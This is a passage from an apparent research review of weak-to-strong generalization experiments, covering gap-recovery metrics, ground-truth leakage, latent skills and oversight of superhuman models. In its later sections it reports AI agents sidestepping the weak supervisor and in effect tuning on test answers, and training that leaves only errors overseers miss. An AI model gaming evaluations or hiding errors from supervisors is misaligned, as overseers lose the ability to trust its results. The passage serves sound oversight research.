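Suppose the supervisor had scored 83%, the student 84% and the ceiling model 85%. The PGR would be 0.5, but the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model would be only 40 puzzles out of 2,000. If the ceiling model solved 120 puzzles that the supervisor missed, and missed 80 that the supervisor solved, the 95% interval for the gap would run from 0.6 to 3.4 points. Even if the student's one-point lead over the supervisor were exact, the PGR could lie anywhere from 0.3 to 1.6. With a slightly smaller gap, the supervisor would outscore the ceiling model in some bootstrap samples, and the PGR would change sign in those samples.

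The bootstrap may also be less reliable in such cases, because dividing by a number near zero produces a few extreme values. In a different field, *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) found that the metrics with the most lopsided distributions also needed the largest samples for accurate bootstrap intervals. EleutherAI excluded four datasets on which all three of its models scored above 0.999 out of 1. When the gap is this small, an experimenter should report the difference in points and make the puzzles harder before trying again.

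### Stopping and tuning without the answers

Suppose the student's accuracy on the test puzzles rises from 50% to 58% early in training, then falls to 55% as it picks up more of the supervisor's mistakes. An experimenter who watches this curve can stop at the peak and report a PGR of 18/45, or 0.40, and a Recovery of 0.23. The student never trained on a correct answer, but the experimenter used 2,000 of them to choose which version to keep, which an overseer without correct answers couldn't have done.

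Burns and colleagues found that stopping at the peak raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on the chat preference data, compared with 15 on the language tasks. The choice of stopping point mattered less with the confidence loss. When the gap between the models was large, stopping by ground truth instead of by the weak labels added 15 points with ordinary training and only about 5 with the confidence loss.

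Some of the apparent benefit of choosing the student's best saved version is noise. If 20 saved versions all had a true accuracy of 55% and their measurement errors were independent, the best of them would score about 57% on average. The errors are partly shared when every version takes the same test, so the inflation would be smaller, but it would still make the student look better than it is.

The invented experiment avoids the leak because the student's copy of the validation set has only the supervisor's labels. The experimenter stops training when the student's agreement with those labels is highest. This method is imperfect because copying the supervisor's mistakes also raises agreement, but a real overseer could use it. Fixing the number of training steps in advance would also avoid the leak. The ceiling model may use correct validation answers because it represents perfect supervision.

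Correct answers can enter through other choices too:

- **Training settings.** An experimenter can tune on one family of generated puzzles and keep another for the final run, much as Burns and colleagues held out some of their datasets.
- **Ways of sampling answers.** Uzunoğlu and colleagues tried three for each chess model and reported the best score, which will tend to be slightly too high.
- **The amount of training data.** For the multiple-choice questions, Uzunoğlu and colleagues set the number of training examples by counting how many of the supervisor's labels were correct, up to a limit of 2,000. They did this to give every method the same amount of data, but an overseer would have to estimate the number.

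### What different patterns of results suggest

An average can hide which puzzles a gain came from. Suppose the experimenter ranks the test puzzles by how many guesses a simple deduction program needs to solve them, then splits them into an easier and a harder half.

| Puzzles | Supervisor | Untrained student | Trained student | Ceiling | PGR | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier half | 60% | 68% | 78% | 95% | 0.51 | 0.37 |
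| Harder half | 20% | 32% | 32% | 75% | 0.22 | 0 |
| All | 40% | 50% | 55% | 85% | 0.33 | 0.14 |

Training improved the student only on the easier puzzles. On the harder ones, it scores 12 points higher than its supervisor, entirely because of abilities it had before training.

Suppose also that a control student trained on shuffled labels reaches 52% at its best. Then 2 of the 5 points probably came from practice with the format or from training in general, and only about 3 came from having the labels matched to their puzzles. The PGR of 0.33 would then be evidence of a small benefit from weak labels, limited to the easier kind of puzzle.

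| Result | Likely causes | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The student scores the same as its supervisor | It has copied the labels, mistakes included | How often it repeats the supervisor's exact wrong answers |
| The student scores below its zero-shot baseline | Training on wrong labels has damaged a skill it already had, as in some of the chess runs by Burns and colleagues | Its accuracy throughout training, and whether correct labels also lower it |
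| The student matches the ceiling | The supervisor's errors were random enough to average out, the ceiling model trained too little, or correct answers leaked | A longer-trained ceiling, the pattern of label errors, and every use of the ground truth |
| The student improves only on easy instances | The labels were reliable only there, or training helped it use an easy method more consistently | The accuracy of the labels at each level of difficulty, and the ceiling's score on hard instances |
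| The student improves just as much with random labels | It learned the answer format, or training brought out something it could already do | The share of unreadable answers before training, and a better prompt for the untrained model |

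## Whether weak labels can bring out a skill that pretraining did not show

A weak-to-strong experiment is informative when the student has a latent skill that it acquired without seeing anyone perform it. If the student has no trace of the skill, weak labels have nothing to bring out. If it learned the skill from demonstrations in its pretraining data, the result suffers from pretraining leakage, because nobody could have demonstrated a superhuman skill to a future model.

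A person who has sorted thousands of seashells into piles by shape, without knowing the name of any species, can learn the names from a beginner who labels a few hundred of the shells and gets a third of them wrong. The sorter only has to work out which name belongs to which pile, and will soon name shells better than the beginner does. Someone who had never looked closely at a shell would learn much less from the same labels.

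Burns and colleagues expect weak supervision to work by eliciting what the strong model already knows, so the supervisor doesn't have to teach it anything new. One of their tests suggests that some language tasks need little teaching. They put five examples with the weak supervisor's labels in the student model's prompt instead of fine-tuning it. Small students did poorly, but the largest did about as well as students fine-tuned on weak labels, or better.

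The dilemma has an exception, because labels also carry information. With enough labels, a student might learn a skill it lacked and then outperform a supervisor whose mistakes are irregular. Theorists have studied when this is possible, and their answers depend heavily on how hard they assume the task is.

### Image models that never saw a label

The small image experiment by Burns and colleagues is the clearest test of a latent skill. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were two networks pretrained with DINO, a method that trains a network to give similar outputs for differently cropped and altered versions of the same picture. DINO uses no labels, so the networks never saw a picture labeled "dog" during pretraining.

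1. AlexNet labels 40,000 pictures from ImageNet, a collection that covers 1,000 kinds of object.
2. The experimenters freeze the DINO network and train a linear probe on its activations to predict AlexNet's labels.
3. They train another probe on the correct labels to get the ceiling.
4. They test everything on 10,000 other pictures.

| DINO network | AlexNet | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
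| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/8, the larger one | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.415 |

Both students clearly beat their supervisor. As in chess, the larger one scored higher but recovered a smaller share of its gap. Prompting can't explain the result, because a DINO network doesn't take instructions.

The experiment therefore shows that weak labels can bring out a skill without demonstrations in at least one case. It is much weaker evidence about language models, partly because the skill was so easy to extract. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of activations, so the network must already have largely separated the kinds of object. An eight-person logic puzzle requires a chain of deductions, and a model could know everything needed for each step without having anything like the finished answer in its activations.

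Averaging may also explain part of the gain. Each kind of object had about 40 training pictures. If AlexNet labels 23 of 40 beagles correctly and spreads its mistakes over several other breeds, "beagle" is still by far the most common label for those pictures. Burns and colleagues did not report a comparison with random errors at the same rate, which would have shown how much AlexNet's particular mistakes mattered. The pictures also contain some indirect human guidance, since photographers usually put one object in the middle of the frame.

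It is difficult to pretrain a language model without demonstrations of a skill, because removing them from ordinary text is much harder than removing class labels from an image dataset.

### Random starts and warm starts

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argue that weak-to-strong generalization depends on pretraining. Their mathematical model is simple enough to picture. Each input x is a list of d numbers, and the correct label depends on a single weighted sum of them:

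y = f(v · x)

The weights v are a unit vector in d dimensions. The supervisor labels the data using a vector that points in a somewhat wrong direction, and the student must move its own vector towards v using only those labels. Statisticians call this a single-index model because one number, the weighted sum, determines the label.

The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how well they match. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In two dimensions, a random arrow has a fair chance of pointing roughly the same way as the true arrow. In d dimensions, the cosine between them is typically about 1/√d. For d = 10,000 that is 0.01, an angle of more than 89 degrees.

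With such a start, the student cannot learn the task if it is hard enough. Yao and colleagues assume that f has no overall upward, downward or U-shaped trend that a student could pick up early, as with f(z) = z³ − 3z. For this function, if the inputs vary equally in all directions, the correlation between the student's outputs and the correct ones is the cube of the match between their arrows. A match of 0.7 gives a correlation of 0.34, but a match of 0.01 gives only one millionth. When the match is that small, a small turn in the right direction improves the student's answers so little that the noise in individual examples hides the improvement.

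The group adapts an earlier theorem to show that a randomly initialized student makes essentially no progress when the number of training examples grows only in proportion to d, even if all the labels are correct. The ceiling model therefore scores below the weak supervisor, so there is no gap to recover.

Pretraining helps by giving the student a better start. In the model, pretraining finds the direction in which unlabelled inputs vary most. If that direction is related to the task, the student's arrow begins at a moderate angle to the true one, and the weak labels only have to settle which end is the front. Near the true arrow, the population gradient of the weak-label loss has a component towards the truth of at least

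μD² − φD

D is the distance between the tips of the student's arrow and the true arrow, μ measures how steeply the true error rises with that distance, and φ is an upper limit on how strongly the supervisor's mistakes can push the student off course. While D is larger than φ/μ, the pull toward the true arrow is certain to be stronger than the push from those mistakes. The student should therefore improve quickly and then level off at a distance that depends on the supervisor's bias. For three example functions, the proof covers only the region within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the true arrow, but in simulations the region extended to about 50 degrees.

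The theorem limits how far from the truth the student ends up, but it doesn't prove that the student ends up closer than its supervisor. In this model, the supervisor's arrow fits the weak labels perfectly, so a student trained to a perfect fit could become a copy of the supervisor. In the simulations, students that trained for too long slowly drifted back towards the supervisor's error.

In one simulation, the supervisor's match with the true arrow was 0.5, and four students started with matches of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The student that started at 0.1 failed, and those that started at 0.7 and 0.9 succeeded. But those two were already closer to the truth than the supervisor before they trained on any labels, so their success is a poor test of whether weak labels can bring out a new skill. A simulation that varied the learning rate, the size of each training step, was a better test. With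 a suitable learning rate, a student that started out worse than its supervisor overtook it. When the rate was too high, every student ended up no better than a random arrow, regardless of its start.

### What the saved versions of Pythia and OLMo show

Yao and colleagues also followed two language models through pretraining, using 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. The task was to pick the more helpful or the more harmless of two chatbot replies. They trained each saved version on 4,000 examples labelled by a smaller model from the same family, with about one billion parameters. They repeated the training with five random seeds and tested each trained model on another 4,000 examples.

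Students made from the earliest versions failed to beat the supervisor. Students made from later versions did better until they passed it, and after that the scores fluctuated without a clear further rise. For Pythia, students made from roughly the first 15 saved versions failed. Pythia's developers saved the model much more often at the start of training, so those versions cover only about 4,000 of its 143,000 training steps, or less than 3%.

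An early version of a large model is hardly a strong student, though, because it may know less than the small model that supervises it. In that case, even correct labels might not raise its score above the supervisor's. The early failures show that size alone wasn't enough on these tasks with 4,000 labels, but not that a model that could score well with correct labels would fail without pretraining.

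The group also trained linear probes on correct labels and compared their accuracy with the students' scores over the first 50 saved versions. Across the two models and two tasks, probe accuracy accounted for 44% to 90% of the variation in student scores. Yao and colleagues consider probe accuracy a better predictor than the model's ordinary evaluation loss. This was clearly true for Pythia, where the loss accounted for 37% of the variation on helpfulness and 26% on harmlessness. For OLMo on helpfulness, the two were nearly equal, at 44% for the probe and 45% for the loss.

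One would expect a strong relationship, since the probe and the student are so similar. Both are linear classifiers on the activations of the same frozen model, but the probe is trained on correct labels and the student on weak ones. The result may therefore mean little more than that students score higher when their ceiling is higher.

None of this distinguishes latent skills from ones demonstrated in pretraining. Web text contains many examples of people judging whether a reply was helpful or offensive, and a model sees more of them as pretraining continues. An experimenter could better distinguish the two by repeating the study with a family of generated problems that has no worked solutions in OLMo's public pretraining data. If students still began to outperform their supervisors at some point in pretraining, demonstrations of that particular task could not be the reason.

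### Students that need no pretraining

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* that a student can surpass its supervisor without any pretraining. They study two-layer networks in which a fixed bottom layer computes random features of the input and the top layer learns how much weight to give each feature. The supervisor has few features and the student has many. The student can surpass the supervisor simply because it is larger, although they also prove limits on how much it can gain.

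Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, work out what happens during training in the same setting. They split the supervisor's output into patterns, from simple to complicated. After training for time t, the student has copied this share of a pattern:

1 − e<sup>−ψt</sup>

The rate ψ is large for simple patterns and small for complicated ones, so the student learns the simple parts of the labels first. If training stops early enough, it never learns most of the complicated parts.

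Suppose the correct answer is one simple pattern of strength 1. The supervisor is too small to represent it exactly, so it produces the pattern at strength 0.9 and adds complicated errors whose squared size is 0.09. Its total squared error is 0.1² + 0.09 = 0.10. Let ψ be 1 for the simple pattern and 0.01 for the errors.

| Training time | Simple pattern copied | Complicated errors copied | Student's squared error |
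|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 5% | 0.011 |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0.100 |

At time 5, the student's error is about a ninth of its supervisor's. By time 1,000 it has become a copy of the supervisor.

The student can't get its error much below 0.011, because it can't learn from the labels that the simple pattern should have strength 1 instead of 0.9. That shortfall alone contributes 0.01, the square of the supervisor's error. Oliveira and Paquette show that the same limit applies generally in their analysis. If the correct function has total size 1 and the supervisor's error is L, the student's error is at least L². The lowest error the student can reach is therefore 0.01 when the supervisor's error is 0.1, and 0.25 when it is 0.5. If the supervisor is too small to learn any of the pattern, the student can't improve on it.

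These formulas are approximations for very large networks that train on unlimited data. They match the simulations closely, but some results rest on an assumption that Oliveira and Paquette have not proved. Their recipe is also hard for an overseer to follow, because when to stop depends on how complicated the correct answer is. If the correct answer mixes simple and complicated patterns, each may need a different stopping time, and the gain can be smaller.

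Other theoretical work suggests the same. The 2025 paper *From Linear to Nonlinear* analyses a linear image network that labels data for a nonlinear one. *Provable weak-to-strong generalization via benign overfitting* shows that, in a simplified classification problem, a student can learn from labels barely better than random guesses.

Yao and colleagues reply that such results show what is possible in particular settings, whereas their own work concerns language models. The two sets of theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about the task. Yao and colleagues choose functions that give a randomly initialized student almost no signal to learn from, and allow few examples. Oliveira and Paquette choose a student that can represent the correct answer and learns its pattern before most of the supervisor's errors. Nobody knows in advance which assumptions better fit a new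 family of generated problems, but the experimenter can find out by training a randomly initialized copy of the student on the same weak labels. If that copy also beats the supervisor, pretraining was not necessary for the gain.

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) describes a case closer to the dilemma. The correct answer has an easy part, which is specific to the task, and a hard part, which many tasks share. The supervisor can learn only the easy part. The student already has the hard part from pretraining and keeps it while learning the easy part from the supervisor's labels. In a logic puzzle, the hard part might be following a long chain of implications, and the easy part might be knowing that knights tell the truth. The mathematics doesn't depend on how the student acquired the hard part, so it doesn't settle whether a latent skill is harder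 to bring out.

They also identify a much less interesting way for a student to beat its supervisor. A supervisor trained with too little regularization (a penalty on extreme weights) fits the noise in its own training data, and a student trained on its labels with a suitable penalty can smooth some of that noise away. In their basic linear model, a student can beat its supervisor only if the supervisor's penalty was too small. Some of the gain in real experiments may therefore come from a badly tuned supervisor. Two easy ways to check are to tune the supervisor properly and to add a student of the same size as the supervisor.

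### Chess models that outplay their data

The human text used to train language models usually includes the work of experts. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) avoided this by training chess models from scratch on the games of weak players only. They used Lichess games from January to October 2023 and trained one model for each of three rating cutoffs (1000, 1300 and 1500), leaving out games with any player rated above the cutoff. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the text of a game one character at a time, without being given a board or a list of the rules.

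The group measured the models' strength in 300 games against three levels of Stockfish. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the players in its data.

The improvement depended on temperature, which controls how a model chooses among possible outputs. At temperature 1, the model picks each move as often as it predicts the players would. At a lower temperature, it picks likely moves more often. If p is a move's probability at temperature 1, its probability at temperature τ is proportional to p<sup>1/τ</sup>. Suppose 40% of weak players find the best move in a position, and the rest split equally among three bad ones.

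| Temperature | Best move | Each bad move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 14% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 5% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% |

At a very low temperature, the model in effect holds a vote among the players and always plays the move with the most votes, so it can beat the best player in its data. Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect imitator can't do this at temperature 1 if every player is equally likely to supply the move in any position, because its expected result is then the average of theirs.

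This works only if the players make different mistakes. Suppose one player always finds the best move in openings but picks a legal move at random in endgames, and another does the reverse. With 30 legal moves and equal numbers of openings and endgames, each player finds the best move about 52% of the time. In any position, one player always picks the best move and the other's guesses are spread evenly over all 30, so the vote picks the best move every time. But if 60% of the players make the same mistake in a position, the vote picks that mistake every time, and the model does worse than the players it learned from.

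Zhang and colleagues think the 1500 model failed because its data lacked diversity. Part of the reason could also be that such a small model can learn only so much from the text of games, since the two successful models stopped at about the same rating. The group also found that most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, as one would expect if the model avoids the occasional blunders that lose games.

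The models learned to play better than anyone in their data. It is debatable whether this counts as a latent skill, because weak players often make good moves. The data contained few games played well throughout, but probably many examples of the individual moves that a 1500-rated player makes. The models became more consistent, which is different from discovering a kind of move that no player in the data had found.

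In a typical weak-to-strong experiment, one small model supplies all the labels, so there is less to average. With generated problems, an experimenter can use several supervisors that fail in different ways. For example, three limited programs could each ignore a different statement in a logic puzzle. If three supervisors each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a majority vote is right 78% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 70% of the time when they all fail on the same questions.

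The vote is also a useful baseline. A student that scores 78% may have only averaged its supervisors' answers, but one that scores 88% must have used something else, such as an ability from pretraining or a regularity it found across many problems.

### Giving the student a skill through reinforcement learning

An experimenter could also create the latent skill by using reinforcement learning on generated problems, similar to the training Deveci and colleagues gave a small model on argumentation. The model could become good at a task that no text explains, because this training doesn't require it to imitate anyone.

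The model has to succeed occasionally before it can improve, because GRPO has no better answer to reinforce if every attempt at a problem fails. If a model guesses at random and gets 16 attempts per puzzle, it will solve about 6% of eight-person knights-and-knaves puzzles at least once. With 20 people, that falls to about one puzzle in 65,000. Rewarding lucky guesses also does little to teach deduction. It makes sense to start with three people and add more as the model improves.

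In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) used reinforcement learning to bring out knowledge that a model had never seen stated. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on facts that were absent from its pretraining data, then asked it what those facts implied. For instance, a model might learn that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded, then have to infer that dogs are warm-blooded. Models often fail at this when the facts are in their weights, though they do well when the same facts are in the prompt.

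The group used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and let the model reason in writing before it answered. On some questions that required combining two facts, the model then did about as well as one with all the facts in its prompt. It also improved on a separate set of facts not used in the reinforcement learning. A common alternative, training on extra sentences that spelled out the implications, gave no measurable improvement on that separate set.

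The model still had difficulty with direct reversals. After training on a fictional celebrity's name followed by a description, it often couldn't supply the name when given the description. Reasoning helped because the model could generate possible names and check each one against what it had learned, but the checks were unreliable.

The model had never read these implied facts, so they were latent in a clear sense. But before the reinforcement learning, Chaudhry and colleagues trained the model on examples of good reasoning written by another model that had the correct answers, so the way of reasoning was not latent. The rewards were also based on correct answers, so this was not a test of weak supervision.

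No published experiment appears to have taken a language model that acquired a skill through reinforcement learning, without demonstrations, and then trained it on weak labels. The image experiment from 2023 is still the closest. A direct test with generated problems might look like this:

1. Invent a board game small enough for a program to compute the result of every position. Since the game is new, no text about its strategy exists.
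2. Train a model to play it by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for winning.
3. Have a weak supervisor label positions as won or lost for the player to move.
4. Fine-tune the trained player on those labels and test it on new positions.
5. Do the same with a copy of the model that never learned to play.

The labels are about judging positions because the trained model already shows its skill at playing. It may have learned to judge positions while learning to play, although nobody rewarded it for saying who was winning. Burns and colleagues similarly suggest that a model able to write complicated code should also be able to judge whether the code does what the user asked.

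Suppose the supervisor judges 65% of positions correctly.

| Student | Score with weak labels | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy that never learned to play | 66% | 72% | 0.14 |
| Trained player | 78% | 90% | 0.52 |

In this invented result, both students learn from the same weak labels, so the 12-point difference between them comes from what the player learned through reinforcement learning. Each student's ceiling comes from the corresponding model. The experimenter should also record the player's zero-shot baseline, since the player might already judge positions well when asked.

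The same game could test an open conjecture by Burns and colleagues that pretraining leakage helps prompting more than it helps fine-tuning, because prompts work best on tasks that a model expects to see in text. If they are right, prompting the trained player with five labelled positions should work much worse than fine-tuning it, even though five examples were often enough for their largest models on language tasks.

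## What results on checkable puzzles say about supervising superhuman models

If a student model learned an invented board game from scratch and then outdid the supervisor that labelled the game's positions, weak labels would have brought out a latent skill, but only for a board game. Safety researchers want to know, for example, whether a superhuman model will tell the truth about code that nobody can read. That task differs from a puzzle in several ways that could make puzzle results too optimistic.

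### Why use a weak supervisor if a program can check the answer?

Problems with a checker need human judgement least. Developers can train a factoring model by multiplying the factors it outputs and rewarding it when the product is right, so they don't have to rely on flawed labels. A critic could say that puzzle experiments therefore study weak supervision on problems where nobody will need it.

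Neither the supervisor nor the student uses the checker during training. The experimenter uses it afterwards to find out whether the student improved or merely became more convincing.

This reply holds only if the checker isn't used in training. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended weak-to-strong training to tasks with many steps, such as finding a product in a simulated online shop. A weak model attempts each task several times. They merge the attempts into a tree that branches where the attempts first differ, search it for the path with the best average score, and train the strong model to imitate that path. In the shop, the weak model's average reward was 47.1, the trained strong model's was 56.9 and the ceiling was 58.3, which gives a PGR of 0.88. The paper describes this as "purely weak supervision", but the scores that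 separate good paths from bad ones come from the shop's scoring program. The strong model therefore learned partly from ground truth, and the PGR doesn't measure what the weak model could have taught it alone.

A checkable problem may be easier for a student, even without access to the checker, because it has a single right answer. In the contest that Wen and colleagues ran, one AI agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, since wrong attempts tend to scatter across different answers. It told the student to pick the most common answer and ignored the supervisor. Agents kept finding ways to solve the mathematics and code tasks without the supervisor, so the team let them develop methods only on the third set of tasks, chat preferences. Picking the most common answer could fail when the question is whether a plan is safe, because most attempts could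 make the same mistake.

### Goals that are hard to define

Everyone who knows the rules of a knights-and-knaves puzzle can agree on the answer. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute call such tasks crisp and contrast them with fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus without being able to explain exactly how. The group worries about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what a set of safety tests implies about a model's behaviour in situations too dangerous to try.

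Puzzles can reproduce part of this problem, the supervisor's systematic errors. If a supervisor always drops the carry in addition, the experimenter can measure how much of that rule the student adopts. An unclear goal is harder to reproduce. Suppose a supervisor grades replies for honesty but penalizes misleading ones only when it notices them. The student could learn to avoid false statements, to avoid misleading people, or to avoid anything the supervisor would object to. To score that student, people would first have to agree on how to grade a reply that is true but misleading.

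Of the tasks in the OpenAI experiment, predicting which chatbot replies people prefer is the closest to a fuzzy one, and its PGR was usually only about 0.1. One might blame this on noise in the human ratings. But if a share e of the test ratings is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of

e + (1 − 2e)a

If every rating is equally likely to be wrong, the errors shrink every gap between models by the same factor and leave the performance gap recovered (PGR) unchanged. For example, when a fifth of the ratings are wrong, true scores of 60%, 65% and 80% become 56%, 59% and 68%, and the PGR is 0.25 either way.

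Systematic errors in the ratings can distort the performance gap. If raters favour long replies, for example, the ceiling model can learn to favour them too, and its score rises as a result. Part of the gap would then measure skill at predicting the raters' bias, which nobody wants the student to recover. The low PGR on chat preferences is still a warning, but this possibility makes it harder to interpret than a low PGR on a puzzle.

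### Human mistakes and human approval

Human supervisors make different mistakes from small models, and Burns and colleagues warn that future models may find those mistakes easier to copy. To test how much this matters on generated problems, an experimenter could first train copies of the student to predict the supervisor's answers to 0, 1,000 or 10,000 other puzzles, then start weak-to-strong training. If the PGR falls steadily as the copies get better at predicting the supervisor, results from students without this practice probably overstate how well future models will do. The PGR dropped almost to zero in the test where the prompt revealed whether the supervisor was right, which suggests that the fall could be large.

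Puzzle experiments with fixed labels also leave out the effect of training a model to win approval. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 50 of them wrong, and the supervisor catches 45 of the 50 mistakes. If training then eliminates the kinds of mistake the supervisor catches and leaves the other answers in the same proportions, about 9% of the model's answers will be wrong, and the supervisor will catch none of them.

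Bowkis and colleagues expect this kind of selection to make errors in AI-written safety research harder to find than errors in human research. They also expect AI systems to make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. They give the example of an AI agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

In a puzzle experiment, an experimenter can let the student propose answers and reward it for those the supervisor accepts. The checker can then count how many wrong answers the supervisor accepts as training continues. Burns and colleagues proposed a similar test of whether a model of human preferences with a high PGR stays accurate when another model is trained to score well on it.

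### Three tasks with three patterns

The differences between tasks in the OpenAI experiment are a more direct reason for caution. The table shows how much the PGR varied within one family of models.

| | Language datasets | Chess puzzles | Chat preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGR with ordinary training | About 0.5 for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor | From near 0 to above 0.4 | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |
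| Effect of a larger student | PGR rises | PGR falls | Little change |
| Most successful method | Confidence loss, nearly 0.8 | Bootstrapping | Extra training on the conversations, which adds 0.1 to 0.2 |

Results on any one of the three kinds of task would not have predicted results on the other two. Weak supervision worked better on language tasks as the student's advantage grew, but worse on chess. Bootstrapping helped in chess but not with chat preferences.

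Burns and colleagues reached a PGR of 0.3 to 0.4 on chat preferences, comparable to the other tasks. They combined the extra training with a stopping point chosen using ground truth, which an overseer wouldn't have. The conversations used for the extra training may also have included replies written by people or stronger models, which would be another form of leakage. They list the difference between the language and preference results as an open question.

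Results also vary within a single kind of task. EleutherAI found weak-to-strong generalization on all 21 language datasets where its models left room for improvement, but none of its attempts to strengthen the effect worked consistently. It tried retraining a fresh student on the first student's answers, changing the loss function, and using probes to remove or replace doubtful labels. Its researchers suggest that ordinary training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks.

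Three tasks are too few to explain the differences. With a generator, an experimenter could test the same methods on 30 problem families and check whether the method that works best on 29 of them also works best on the thirtieth. If it usually doesn't, there is little reason to expect it to work on judgements about honesty.

### Trying a method on a different task

The automated search by Wen and colleagues is one of the few tests of whether a weak-to-strong method developed on one task works on another. Nine AI agents each started from a different vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data, then chose their own experiments and shared code and findings. Agents that started without separate suggestions soon converged on a few ideas and made less progress.

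One of their methods corrects the supervisor's labels before the student trains on them:

1. Ask the untrained strong model which of two chat replies is better, using several prompts and showing the replies in both orders.
2. Estimate how reliable the supervisor is on each type of example, based on its confidence and on how firmly and consistently the strong model prefers one reply.
3. Combine the two opinions with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.
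4. Train the student on the combined labels, use its predictions to improve the estimates, and repeat.

Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor is right on 60% of such examples, the combined probability for A is

(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.61

The method therefore overrides the supervisor's label. If the strong model had given A only a 52% chance, the result would be 0.42, and the supervisor's label would stand. The method can correct a label only where the strong model already gives a different answer a clearly higher probability.

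This is probably why the method failed when Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4. It had a PGR of 0.78 in the small-model experiment, but improved Sonnet's score by only 0.5 points, which was within noise. The researchers report that the base model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They had asked it only to answer A or B, and think letting it reason first might have worked better. Anthropic described this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account, it was the label-correcting method. The method that reached 0.97 may therefore never have been tested at that scale.

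The move to mathematics and code was more successful on small models, at least for the best method and after the team had retuned the method's settings. These tests are better evidence than the 0.97 result, because the agents could submit unlimited answers during the search and so, in effect, tuned their methods on the test set. Retuning would be harder for an overseer who had no correct answers for the new task.

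A harder test set from the same source is not enough to show that a method will transfer. Wen and colleagues trained on easier mathematics and code problems and tested on harder ones, but methods that exploited patterns in the data still scored well. They recommend searching for methods on several kinds of task and running the final test on entirely new datasets, which a generator can easily produce.

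*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports broader transfer for a different kind of research. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would reduce ten bad behaviours in models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also reduced the bad behaviour on a separate benchmark, in open-ended conversations designed to provoke it, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. This is encouraging for automated safety research on goals less clearly defined than a puzzle's. But the agents were not trying to make a strong model surpass a weak supervisor, so the result doesn't show that a weak-to-strong method would transfer as well.

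Filters for weak labels seem to transfer when the question format stays the same. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a network to recognize a supervisor's correct answers on one multiple-choice exam, then applied it to other multiple-choice tests, where it ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 92% of the time. A filter trained on one set of mathematics problems did so 83% of the time on a harder set. Filters became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trained a classifier on school science questions to predict which questions a strong model could answer. The classifier generalized somewhat to other subjects, including mathematics word problems.

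A filter that transfers may still add little to the student's score. In the mathematics experiment by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, the supervisor solved 4.3% of the test problems and the untrained student solved 10.9%. After training, the student reached 19.6% with a random sample of weak labels, 22.0% with filtered labels and 22.9% with correct answers. The filter therefore accounts for 2.4 points of an 11.1-point gain. An older Qwen model improved at mathematics with rewards assigned by coin flip, so this experiment with newer Qwen models would also need a random-label control to show how much of the gain came from the labels.

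### Supervisors on unfamiliar ground

People overseeing superhuman systems will often have to judge things unlike anything they trained on. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) compare this to a radiologist reading scans from an unfamiliar machine. They trained AlexNet, the image classifier from the 2023 experiment, on ordinary ImageNet pictures and had it label versions corrupted in 19 ways. For 11 of the 19, the stronger model trained on those labels scored below AlexNet.

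They then tried three more realistic changes and compared ordinary training with their own method, RAVEN, which uses three supervisors.

| Pictures to label | Supervisor | Student, ordinary training | Student, RAVEN | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 43.8% | 46.8% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images from a different period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 29.5% | 59.7% |
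| ImageNet, with no change | 54.9% | 66.8% | 67.9% | 74.5% |

After ordinary training, the student scored 12 points above its supervisor on familiar pictures, but the difference was between −0.5 and 3 points on unfamiliar ones, even though the student had much more room to improve there.

RAVEN starts by training the student only on pictures that all three supervisors label the same way. It then uses all the pictures, alternating between updating the student and adjusting each supervisor's weight according to how well the weighted labels fit the student's predictions. The most accurate supervisor usually ended up with the most weight, even though the method had no correct answers to check the supervisors against.

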